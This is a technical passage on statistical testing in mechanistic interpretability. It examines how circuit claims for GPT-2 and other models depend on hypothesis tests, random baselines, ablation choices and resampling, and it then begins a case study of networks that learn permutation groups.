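The most thorough application to circuits is *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), in which Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from small transformers built by compiling a program into weights, so the correct circuit was known. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Researchers had found the other four in trained models: the IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit (the task with the years of a war) in GPT-2 small, an induction circuit in a two-layer model, and a docstring circuit in a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

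The first three tests ask whether a circuit is ideal.

*Equivalence* requires the circuit and the full model to be equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. Shi and colleagues allowed some tolerance, so the circuit could score higher on 40% to 60% of prompts.

The independence test compares the full model's score on each prompt with its score after the circuit is removed. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the two sets of scores should be unrelated.

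*Minimality* means that every connection in the circuit matters. To estimate the effect of deleting an unnecessary connection, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, assumed that the path was useless, and deleted one of the path's connections. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if there is enough evidence that deleting it does not have a larger effect than 90% of these deletions.

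| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that failed the equivalence test did so by wide margins. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%. The paper contradicts itself on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main results list it as minimal, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its connections had effects distinguishable from those of useless ones.

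In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes when the test fails to reject it. (The caption of the results table gives the opposite rule, but the text and the p-values for independence fit this reading.) A circuit that isn't ideal is therefore more likely to pass when there is less data, which gives an analyst who wants a pass a reason to stop collecting prompts. Under Shi and colleagues' equivalence test, a circuit that beats the model on 2 of 10 prompts has a p-value of about 0.18 and passes, while one that beats it on 20 of 100, the same share, fails decisively.

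*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not establish equivalence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference, so failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, but on only 40 text sequences, which may be too few to detect a modest relationship.

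### The same circuits against random ones

Shi and colleagues also asked the easier question of whether the circuit is better than a random one. They built each random circuit by tracing random paths from input to output until it had the required number of connections, and drew 100 for each comparison. In this test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats random ones no more than 90% of the time, and the circuit passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis. At a 5% significance threshold, it must beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits.

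The four discovered circuits did well. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of their model's connections. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of GPT-2 small. That sounds astonishing for a small circuit, but a network with a random tenth of its connections missing has usually lost something important. If each connection survived independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all of a 68-connection circuit survived would be:

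$$0.9^{68} \approx 0.0008$$

The random circuit would have lost about seven of the 68 on average. The result shows that the published circuits contain connections the model depends on heavily, and that such circuits are very unlikely to arise by chance. It does not show that nothing outside the circuit contributes.

Results were more mixed when Shi and colleagues removed the circuits. Knocking out any of the four did more damage than knocking out random connections from outside it. When the random connections came from the whole model, knocking out the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage, but knocking out any of the other three still did. Shi and colleagues then increased the size of the random knockouts and found that, for IOI and greater-than, knocking out the complete model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone.

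The knockout method helps explain this result. Shi and colleagues replaced each removed connection's value with its value on a similar prompt, which for IOI contained different names. Replacing every connection amounts to running the intact model on that other prompt. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears there, so the model should have little preference between them. Replacing only the circuit's connections mixes values from the two prompts, and the parts of the network still processing the original prompt may then push the output towards the wrong name.

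Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full model prefers "Mary" by 3.5 logits. Replacing everything might bring the preference to 0, a change of 3.5. Replacing only the circuit might bring it to −1, a change of 4.5, so a smaller intervention can have a larger effect. This pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation. They conclude that damage from a knockout cannot by itself establish a circuit's quality, particularly when the knockout uses replaced tokens.

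### Removing half of a circuit

The published circuits were far better than random, but they included connections that contributed little. Shi and colleagues deleted connections one at a time, starting with those that had the smallest effects, and could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

Some of the excess in the IOI circuit may come from a difference in definitions. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion allowed for backup heads, many of which would look useless in a test that deletes connections from an otherwise complete circuit. They also used mean ablation, and their circuit was a set of heads, so they did not claim that every connection was needed. One cannot tell from the result whether anyone kept the extra parts because they fit the expected explanation.

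Testing components one at a time can also make them look indispensable when they could be removed together. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a circuit of three components in which removing any one breaks faithfulness, but removing the second and third together does not. This could happen if the second raises the score for the right answer and the third lowers it by the same amount, so that each is needed only to offset the other.

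### Later comparisons and what they matched

Several later studies have compared circuits with random sets, mostly with clear results. In Makou and colleagues' study of token copying, all six tests against random baselines were significant after correction for multiple testing. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that cutting the IOI circuit lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, near the 0.50 expected from guessing, whereas cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. That contrast is unusually sharp, but the models had been given extra training to concentrate the behaviour in few connections, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary models.

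Random connections are a weak baseline, because most connections have almost no effect on a given task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used a stronger one. It ranked connections by their estimated importance for telling whether a noun refers to something living, then compared the top 20 with 100 other sets of 20 drawn from ranks 21 to 200. None of the other sets did as much damage as the top 20 in any of the models.

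The margin was much narrower in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studied a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. The identified circuit of six attention heads scored 0.953, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and 8 of the 200 sets equalled or beat the circuit. The paper also defends its choice by arguing that the circuit has a clean interpretation which random sets generally lack. That argument is weak unless someone has tried equally hard to interpret those eight sets, because a person who had started with one of them might have found a clean interpretation there too.

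For a fair comparison, the random sets must resemble the circuit in every respect except the one under test. Size is the most obvious respect, and Mahale shows how a comparison can mislead when sizes are not matched. Mahale measured how often two defensible analyses of the same behaviour led to different claims about it. Across all circuit sizes together, the claims differed in 73% of pairs for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones. With size held fixed, the order reversed, with 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. Mahale treats the first result as an artefact of the mix of sizes.

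A head's layer also matters, because heads in late layers can affect the output directly and random heads from early layers may not. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, therefore replaced each discovered head with a random one from the same layer. A second control also matched the heads' amount of attention to the image, to check whether the discovered heads mattered only because they attended to it heavily.

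The outcome can also depend on how the rest of the network is ablated. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept a named set of heads and replaced the outputs of all the others. With one replacement value, the named heads did no better than a random set of the same size or no heads at all. With the average over matched prompts, the test did rank the sets. The authors report in an appendix that an error in their first version of this control biased the results. If the error had favoured their circuit and nobody had rechecked the control, the result would have looked like rigorous confirmation.

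### A randomisation test for the negation head

The hypothetical negation head had an effect of 0.2, the largest among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. To test whether this is more than a search through 144 heads would turn up anyway, the analyst can run the whole analysis on $B$ null models, such as copies of GPT-2 small with random weights. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

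The 1 in the numerator counts the real network. If the null hypothesis is true, the real network is one more draw from the same source, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ scores. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. A published p-value of 0.000, like the one Shi and colleagues report for the greater-than circuit on the independence test, comes from leaving out the 1.

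There are two ways to allow for the 144 heads. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. If the analyst compares each head with the head in the same position in every null network, at an overall level of 5%, then:

$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{0.05}{144} \quad\Rightarrow\quad B + 1 \ge 2{,}880 \quad\Rightarrow\quad B \ge 2{,}879$$

With fewer than 2,879 null networks, no head can pass, however strong its effect. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* similarly used too few random sets. With only 20, its smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, which could not be significant after correction for 12 settings. It needed at least 239 sets.

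The alternative is to compare the best real head with the best head in each null network. The analyst scores all 144 heads in every network and keeps only the highest score from each. This leaves a single comparison, so $1/(B+1) \le 0.05$ requires only $B = 19$ null networks. Each null network has the same 144 chances to produce a high score, so the comparison accounts for the search across heads, and it remains valid when the heads' scores are correlated. If the best real head scores 0.2 and the best heads in 19 null networks all score lower, p = 1/20 = 0.05. If one of them reaches 0.2, p doubles to 0.10, so in practice a few hundred null networks would be better.

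Researchers must repeat on the null networks every choice that depended on the data. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) looked in GPT-2 small for heads that detect whether a token has occurred before. Four candidates together attended to repeated tokens far more selectively than any of 10,000 random groups of four heads. But the four highest-scoring heads in any network would beat nearly all other groups of four, even if every score were noise, and GPT-2 small has about 17 million such groups. The paper also ran the same search on a randomly initialised network with the same architecture, which is a better check, and found no such heads.

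The result of comparing a circuit with a random network can also depend on the measure. The normalised patching effect divides a head's effect by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, which was 6 logits in the negation example. A random network has not learned that "not open" means "closed", so its two runs might differ by only 0.01 logits. A head that shifts the result by 0.005 logits would then score 0.5, higher than the real head's 0.2. In raw logits, the real head's shift is 1.2, which is 240 times as large. An analyst who chooses between the two measures after seeing the results can make either head look more important, so a null model does not by itself solve the problem of forking paths.

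### What a null model can and cannot establish

If a published circuit scored higher than a random network in raw logits, that would not prove much. A random network cannot use language, so almost any head that does something in the trained network will look exceptional by comparison.

| Claim | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Training produced this structure | The same architecture with random weights |
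| The layers produced it, not the embeddings | Trained embeddings with random layers |
| These heads matter more than others | Random sets from the same model, matched for size and layer |
| The circuit is specific to this task | Circuits for other tasks in the same model |
| The head has this role | Heads or predictions that fit a rival role |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for pairs of tasks, including IOI and arithmetic. In the smallest circuits, the two tasks shared a core of 38% to 61% with one discovery method and 11% to 31% with another. This core was mostly MLPs. A circuit can outperform every random set of its size because it contains parts that the model needs for nearly every task.

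Role labels are the hardest to test this way, because the p-value does not depend on the label. A head whose effect exceeds that of the best head in every null network does so whether the analyst calls it a "negation head" or a "recent-adjective head". *The Anxiety of Influence* describes a head that was first labeled incorrectly even though it scored far above chance on the test for repeated tokens. The study reclassified it because it attends strongly to all the earlier text, repeated or not.

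Testing a head's proposed role requires a null hypothesis under which the head matters but does something else. *Circuit Condensation* makes such a comparison for one circuit. An intervention flipped the answer as predicted in 93% of pairs, compared with 3% for a random set of the same size and 0% for a sham hypothesis about the mechanism.

The negation analyst could write ten new pairs of sentences, each with one like "The door is not open" and one like "The door is not only open but wide open". If the head merely reacts to the word "not", its push towards "closed" should be about equally strong in both sentences, and which one shows the stronger push should be a matter of chance. There are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 ways for the ten pairs to turn out. If the push is stronger in the truly negated sentence all ten times, p = 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The analyst chose this head before writing the sentences,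 so no correction for the other 143 heads is necessary. The result would be strong evidence against the explanation that the head merely reacts to "not", but it wouldn't rule out other explanations that predict the same difference.

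## How the analyst's choices change the circuit that is found

The tests in the previous section changed the network or the circuit. Researchers have also kept the network and the behaviour fixed and changed one decision about the analysis, to see whether the circuit or its score changes. Sometimes two defensible analyses of the same network find circuits that have almost nothing in common.

### Where the 87% for IOI came from

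Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues (2024) recalculated this score in other reasonable ways and found that it depended heavily on the details of the method.

The level of detail in the test made a large difference to the score. Wang and colleagues described which heads pass information to which others, but tested the circuit by ablating only the heads outside it. This left every connection between the remaining heads intact, including direct ones from the previous token heads to the name movers, which the description leaves out. When Miller and colleagues kept only the described connections, the average score rose to almost 150%. This is worse than 87%, because the aim is to match the model, and a perfect match would score 100%.

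The way of averaging matters too. The 87% is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's. One could instead calculate the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios, which Miller and colleagues consider more natural. Suppose that the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The two calculations give:

$$\frac{3 + 1}{4 + 0.5} \approx 0.89 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{0.5}\right) \approx 1.38$$

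If a circuit is too weak on one prompt and too strong on another, dividing its average score by the full model's average can let the errors cancel. Computing a ratio for each prompt instead can give enormous values, because the denominator is close to zero when the model barely prefers either name. Some indirect object identification (IOI) prompts scored over 10,000%.

Wang and colleagues combined prompts with two different name orders into a single score. In prompts such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the repeated name is the second of the two names introduced. The circuit scored systematically higher on the other prompts, where the repeated name is introduced first, so the single score depends partly on how many prompts of each kind were used.

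Mean ablation also requires choosing how many reference prompts to average over. The score rose as Miller and colleagues used more prompts, and about four were enough to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts retains some information about particular names and pushes the model towards those wrong answers, while a larger average removes that information. The small number may have been an accident, because the public code for the IOI experiments divides the requested number of prompts among all the sentence templates, apparently by mistake, and Miller and colleagues think the original code did the same.

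The type of ablation can matter even more. In another case, a circuit in a Pythia model identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Replacing the rest of the network's activations with those from another prompt, instead of with an average, reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero. Activations from another athlete's prompt push the model towards that athlete's sport, whereas an average leaves its choice among the three to chance.

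Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to complete the sentence, including whatever makes it output a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences tests only for how it picks the right name. Defining the correct circuit with one kind of ablation and searching for it with another can make a good method look bad. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms on tiny compiled transformers, defining the correct circuit by zero ablation but searching with activations from other prompts, and the results were fairly weak. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both and had all three algorithms search over connections, each recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

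### Effects that vary from prompt to prompt

Those results concern the score of a circuit that somebody had already found. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked at the earlier step of deciding which connections belong in a circuit. For a connection $e$, a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, they define the effect as:

$$S_e(x, x') = Y\big(x,\ e \text{ taken from } x'\big) - Y(x)$$

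Here $Y$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. This number is exact for a single pair of prompts. But a circuit is meant to explain a behaviour in general, so the analyst averages over many pairs and keeps the connections with the largest averages.

In GPT-2 small, on the task about the years of a war, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For a connection with an average effect of 0.2, the effect on a single prompt would typically differ from that average by about 0.1.

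Measuring every effect exactly is slow because each of the model's roughly 32,000 connections needs its own run, so researchers often use edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP estimates each effect by multiplying the change in a connection's activation by the slope of the output measure. This is accurate only where the slope stays roughly constant. A variant called EAP-IG instead averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With plain EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

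A connection's average effect can be measured fairly precisely even when the effect varies a lot between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But the analyst then uses a cut-off to decide which connections belong in the circuit, and small errors can change the result for connections near it. If the cut-off is 0.1 and two connections have true averages of 0.101 and 0.099, the standard error of about 0.005 is larger than the gap between them, so whether each one is included is nearly a matter of luck. A network with thousands of connections can have many such cases.

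Some of the variation may also come from the model itself. A connection that matters on only half of the prompts has a highly variable effect, even if every measurement is perfect.

### The same network analysed again

Méloux and colleagues next measured how much the circuits themselves change. They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with three tasks: IOI, the task with the years, and subject-verb agreement. They resampled each dataset 100 times by drawing prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all.

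Circuits were compared by their overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them (the Jaccard index). The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
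| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits are equally large, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their connections. Oddly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones. A resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with repeats making up the rest, which may partly explain the difference. The last row also leaves out the verb task, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

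Changing the search settings had a larger effect. For the task with the years, two versions of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet their circuit errors were 19% and 20%, so an analyst relying on the usual score would have almost no reason to prefer either one.

The IOI results for the same model are weaker evidence, because all seven settings gave a circuit error of at least 69%, and poor explanations are likely to disagree. But two of the settings returned the same six connections with different errors, 69% and 82%. Presumably the circuits were tested with different replacement values, which would make this another case of the problem Miller and colleagues reported.

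Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change, but they are cautious about the cause. Some of this instability might disappear with more prompts or a better approximation, while non-identifiability would persist with unlimited data. Their results are compatible with either explanation.

### One task, several mechanisms

A circuit might also change with the prompts because the model handles some prompts differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the usual workflow cannot reveal this because it averages over every example and returns a single circuit. They call the workflow "hypothesis-driven" because it rests on the untested assumption that one mechanism serves the whole task.

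To show the danger, one study deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks: addition, as in "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The researchers searched for circuits in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and kept the top 5% of connections. On their scale, a circuit that scores 1 matches the full model, and one that scores 0 does no better than ablating everything.

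| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit combined two mechanisms. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% came only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% were in both. The faithfulness score did not show this, so someone who saw only the last row might conclude that one mechanism handles both tasks.

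An analyst would be unlikely to mix these tasks by accident, so Rai and colleagues also wrote 32 variants of four ordinary tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit found on one variant worked about as well on the second as the circuit found on that second variant. Across three models and 136 pairs, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

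In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All nine pairs for sequence completion, a copying task, transferred in both directions.

The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms within a task. One-way transfer is ambiguous, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge, because one variant may use everything the other uses plus something extra. They estimated the noise by resampling the test prompts, which does not capture how much a circuit changes when someone runs the search again.

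### Grouping the examples first

One proposed remedy is to group the examples before searching for a circuit. For each example, the method records which connections have the largest estimated effects and compresses this record to 20 numbers. It then uses a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar numbers, and searches for a circuit in each group.

On a dataset for GPT-2 small that combined indirect object identification (IOI) with sequence completion, the method produced seven groups, each with examples from only one task. Random groups mixed the two tasks.

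Within a single task, the results were weaker. Among the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer, the groups largely matched the variants. Four of these pairs produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants, compared with two when the groups were random. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than a random split. Rai and colleagues rightly treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

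The "data-driven" method still depends on the analyst, who chooses the dataset, the measure and the clustering method, and on someone to interpret each group. In their within-task experiments, Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of variants they had written, because the automatic criterion produced too many groups. An analyst who doesn't know the right number could try several and keep the one whose groups make sense.

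### Does the algorithm still have to come first?

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) distinguishes methods that look for concepts supplied in advance from methods that discover concepts in a network's activations. The corresponding question for circuits is whether an analyst must specify an algorithm before finding one in a real language model. The work on indirect object identification (IOI) began with an algorithm in mind.

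Finding a circuit no longer requires a hypothesis about what it computes. ACDC, EAP-IG and the clustering method need only examples and an output measure to return a set of connections. The analyst forms a hypothesis afterwards, when explaining what those connections compute. Only a what-then-where search still has to start from a hypothesized algorithm.

The analyst still chooses the pairs of prompts that an automatic search compares, so automation has mostly shifted the influence of the analyst's expectations to that choice rather than removing it.

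### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou and colleagues warn against treating every difference between circuits as a difference in mechanism. In their copying task, the model reads a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C, and should answer D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they ran ACDC three times on fresh data.

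In the largest of the five Pythia models, two circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for two circuits from the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of specialisation, since most of the difference between circuits came from running the search again. Of the connections that appeared in only one band, about 90% turned up in just one of the three runs.

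To see what these connections do, Makou and colleagues added them to the core of connections found in every condition. They then compared the gain in accuracy on the band where the connections came from with the gain on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the original band}}$$

A transfer efficiency near 0 would mean that the connections help only their own band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the original band and 0.733 on the others, so the transfer efficiency was 0.97. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models, and from 0.94 to 0.99 in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement.

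The type of ablation also affected this result. Under mean ablation, transfer efficiency in the largest model dropped to 0.66, but the core alone barely worked in that test, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Under zero ablation, the small remaining advantage on the original band disappeared, but the three largest models also fell to near chance, so any advantage would have been hard to detect.

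Makou and colleagues also found the level-of-detail problem seen in the IOI figure. When they kept all outgoing connections from the core's components, instead of only the selected ones, the core's accuracy rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. A comparison at that level could make almost any version of the circuit look complete.

### Telling one mechanism from two

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that circuits for a copying task transferred well. They also changed the prompts in different ways. Replacing common tokens with rare ones leaves the required computation the same, but asking about the eighth object in a list, or adding a third person to an IOI sentence, may require extra computation.

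A test for separate mechanisms is convincing only if it detects them when they exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two known routes to the answer. If the prompt began with one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt; if it began with another, the model had to ignore the prompt and use a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating a group of attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating a group of MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the routes were separate.

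ACDC found different circuits for the two cues in all six models. Circuits from repeated searches for the same cue had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different cues. Transfer efficiency between the cues was −0.056, so connections specific to one cue's circuit did not help with the other cue. The method can evidently detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

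For two variants of a natural task, A and B, the competing explanations make different predictions:

| Test | One shared mechanism | Two separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Run A's circuit on B | Works about as well as B's own circuit | Fails |
| Add the connections found only for A to the shared core | Helps on both | Helps only on A |
| Remove the parts found only for A from the whole model | Similar effect on both | Damages only A |

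Each search should be repeated several times so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for a difference between variants. The results should also hold under more than one type of ablation. If the last test shows no effect, that alone would not settle the question, because a backup pathway may have taken over. The results can also be mixed, because two variants can share most of a mechanism and differ in one step.

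Rai and colleagues' seven pairs would be well suited to all three tests. Their transfer experiment covers the first, and the other two would show whether the parts specific to each variant have separate functions.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove instability instead of measuring it. Their method works with any search algorithm. It deletes a random part of the dataset, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than a preset share $\tau$ of the runs. If the runs disagree too much about a component, the method abstains and leaves it out.

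The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If each example has a probability $p$ of deletion in every run, that number is:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

In the experiments on images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, so $r = \lfloor 1.17 \rfloor = 1$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee therefore covers a change to a single image.

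If someone replaces one image, the replacement makes no difference in the 60% of runs where the method deletes that image anyway. The component's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, which is still a majority.

Anani and colleagues' reasoning shows only that the majority stays the same. The method's decision about the component can still change, although they state that it does not. If the search always includes a component unless one particular new image is present, adding that image would lower the component's share from 100% to 60%, and the method would then abstain.

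Anani and colleagues report larger guarantees, with $r$ up to 59. With the same voting threshold, $r = 59$ requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, so it suits only large datasets.

The certified circuits were also smaller. In GPT-2 small, they used 58% fewer connections than EAP-IG's circuits for IOI and 75% fewer for the task with the years, with 100% accuracy on both. Many of the connections in an ordinary circuit therefore seem to be unnecessary for a correct answer.

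The image results are less convincing as evidence that certified circuits explain the model better. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails isn't reproducing what the model does, although Anani and colleagues present this result as better generalisation. They also tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a circuit that tends to label any image "crocodile" would score well on the crocodile images.

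The certificate doesn't cover most of the analyst's choices. It holds for one search algorithm with one measure, one type of ablation and one level of detail, and it doesn't apply to role labels. It also doesn't correct a biased dataset, since a few edits leave the bias in place. If all 200 prompts contain "not", the certified circuit may be a very stable account of how the model responds to that word. The method can also drop real parts. If two pathways each suffice and the search picks each of them in half the runs, neither gets enough votes to be included in the certified circuit.

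For the language tasks, Anani and colleagues tuned the method's own deletion rate and threshold separately for each task and reported the best configuration. They disclosed this, and the certificate for the chosen settings may still be valid, but the reported sizes and accuracies come from the most favourable settings.

### An unstable circuit and a selected one

None of these experiments measured whether analysts choose the version that suits them. The circuits changed because the prompts or settings did, and an analyst with no expectation would have seen the same changes. The small number of prompts behind the 87% IOI figure looks like a programming mistake, and nothing suggests that Wang and colleagues tried other numbers and kept the best one.

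Instability becomes confirmation bias only when an expectation affects which version of the circuit the analyst keeps. Suppose seven defensible settings give seven circuits with almost the same score, and the hypothetical negation head appears in two of them. An analyst who picks one setting at random will report the head with probability 2/7, or about 29%.

Another analyst expects the head, tries the settings in random order, and stops as soon as it appears or after three attempts. The chance of reporting it is now:

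$$1 - \frac{5}{7} \cdot \frac{4}{6} \cdot \frac{3}{5} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 71\%$$

The network and the seven circuits are the same in both cases, so the rise from 29% to 71% comes entirely from the stopping rule. The second analyst can easily mistake two circuits without the expected head for signs of a bad setting, and a third that has it for the result of fixing that setting.

Two analysts may report the same connections with the same score even if they tried different settings to find them. A reader who sees only the published circuit cannot tell the analysts apart without a record of every setting each one tried.

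## Cases in which a fitting explanation was later revised

Sometimes an explanation passes every test its authors run, and its weakness appears only when another team studies the same behaviour. In the best-documented case, three teams studied small networks that learn to combine permutations. They used the same task and architecture, but each described the algorithm differently. Two shorter cases concern attention heads that copy repeated text and neurons in image models that respond to one class of object. Such revisions show that the first evidence was insufficient, but they don't show that the people who gathered it were biased.

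### Groups, cosets and representations

A permutation rearranges items. For items in places numbered 1, 2 and 3, the permutation written 231 moves the item in place 1 to place 2, the item in place 2 to place 3, and the item in place 3 to place 1. The six permutations of three places are 123 (which moves nothing), 213, 132, 321, 231 and 312.

Combining any two of the six permutations of three items gives one of the six. Here $xy$ means doing $y$ first and then $x$. If $x$ is 213 and $y$ is 132, then $xy$ is 231, while $yx$ is 312, so the order matters. A set with such an operation is a group if the operation is associative, one element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call this group $S_3$.

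A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The permutations 123 and 213 form one, because both leave place 3 alone. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. Depending on which of the two comes first, the cosets of this subgroup sort the permutations by the answer to one of two questions:

| Question | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the item in place 3 go? | 321, 231 | 132, 312 | 123, 213 |
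| Which place does the item that ends up in place 3 come from? | 321, 312 | 132, 231 | 123, 213 |

A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. If we number the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3, every permutation in $S_3$ corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. $S_3$ has two other irreducible representations, which both use single numbers. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign representation assigns 1 to those that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number.

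The networks in this case mostly learned $S_5$, the group of 120 permutations of five places. The network receives two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and must pick their product from the 120 possible answers. It has one hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons, and each neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}[L(x) + R(y)]$$

where $L$ and $R$ are functions learned in training and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron then raises or lowers the logit of every possible answer $z$. Researchers can run all 14,400 input pairs, and mathematicians understand the group thoroughly, so few settings are more favourable for interpretability.

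### An algorithm that multiplies matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use a representation $\rho$ as follows:

1. Convert $x$ and $y$ into the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(xy)$.
3. For each possible answer $z$, compute the trace of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal.

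The trace is highest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when $z = xy$, the correct answer. With the triangle representation of $S_3$, the correct answer scores 2, the three answers that differ from it by a swap score 0, and the two that differ by a rotation score −1.

If this is right, the weights should consist of the matrix entries of a few representations, the hidden neurons should contain $\rho(xy)$, and the outputs should follow the traces. Chughtai and colleagues found all of this in their main network. The sign representation and a 4×4 one called the standard representation accounted for almost all of the input weights. The standard representation is the equivalent of the triangle, with five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. Traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs.

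The ablation results also fitted the explanation. When the researchers removed the standard representation's $\rho(xy)$ from the hidden neurons, the loss (a measure of error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 expected from guessing. Removing the separate $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ parts made no difference.

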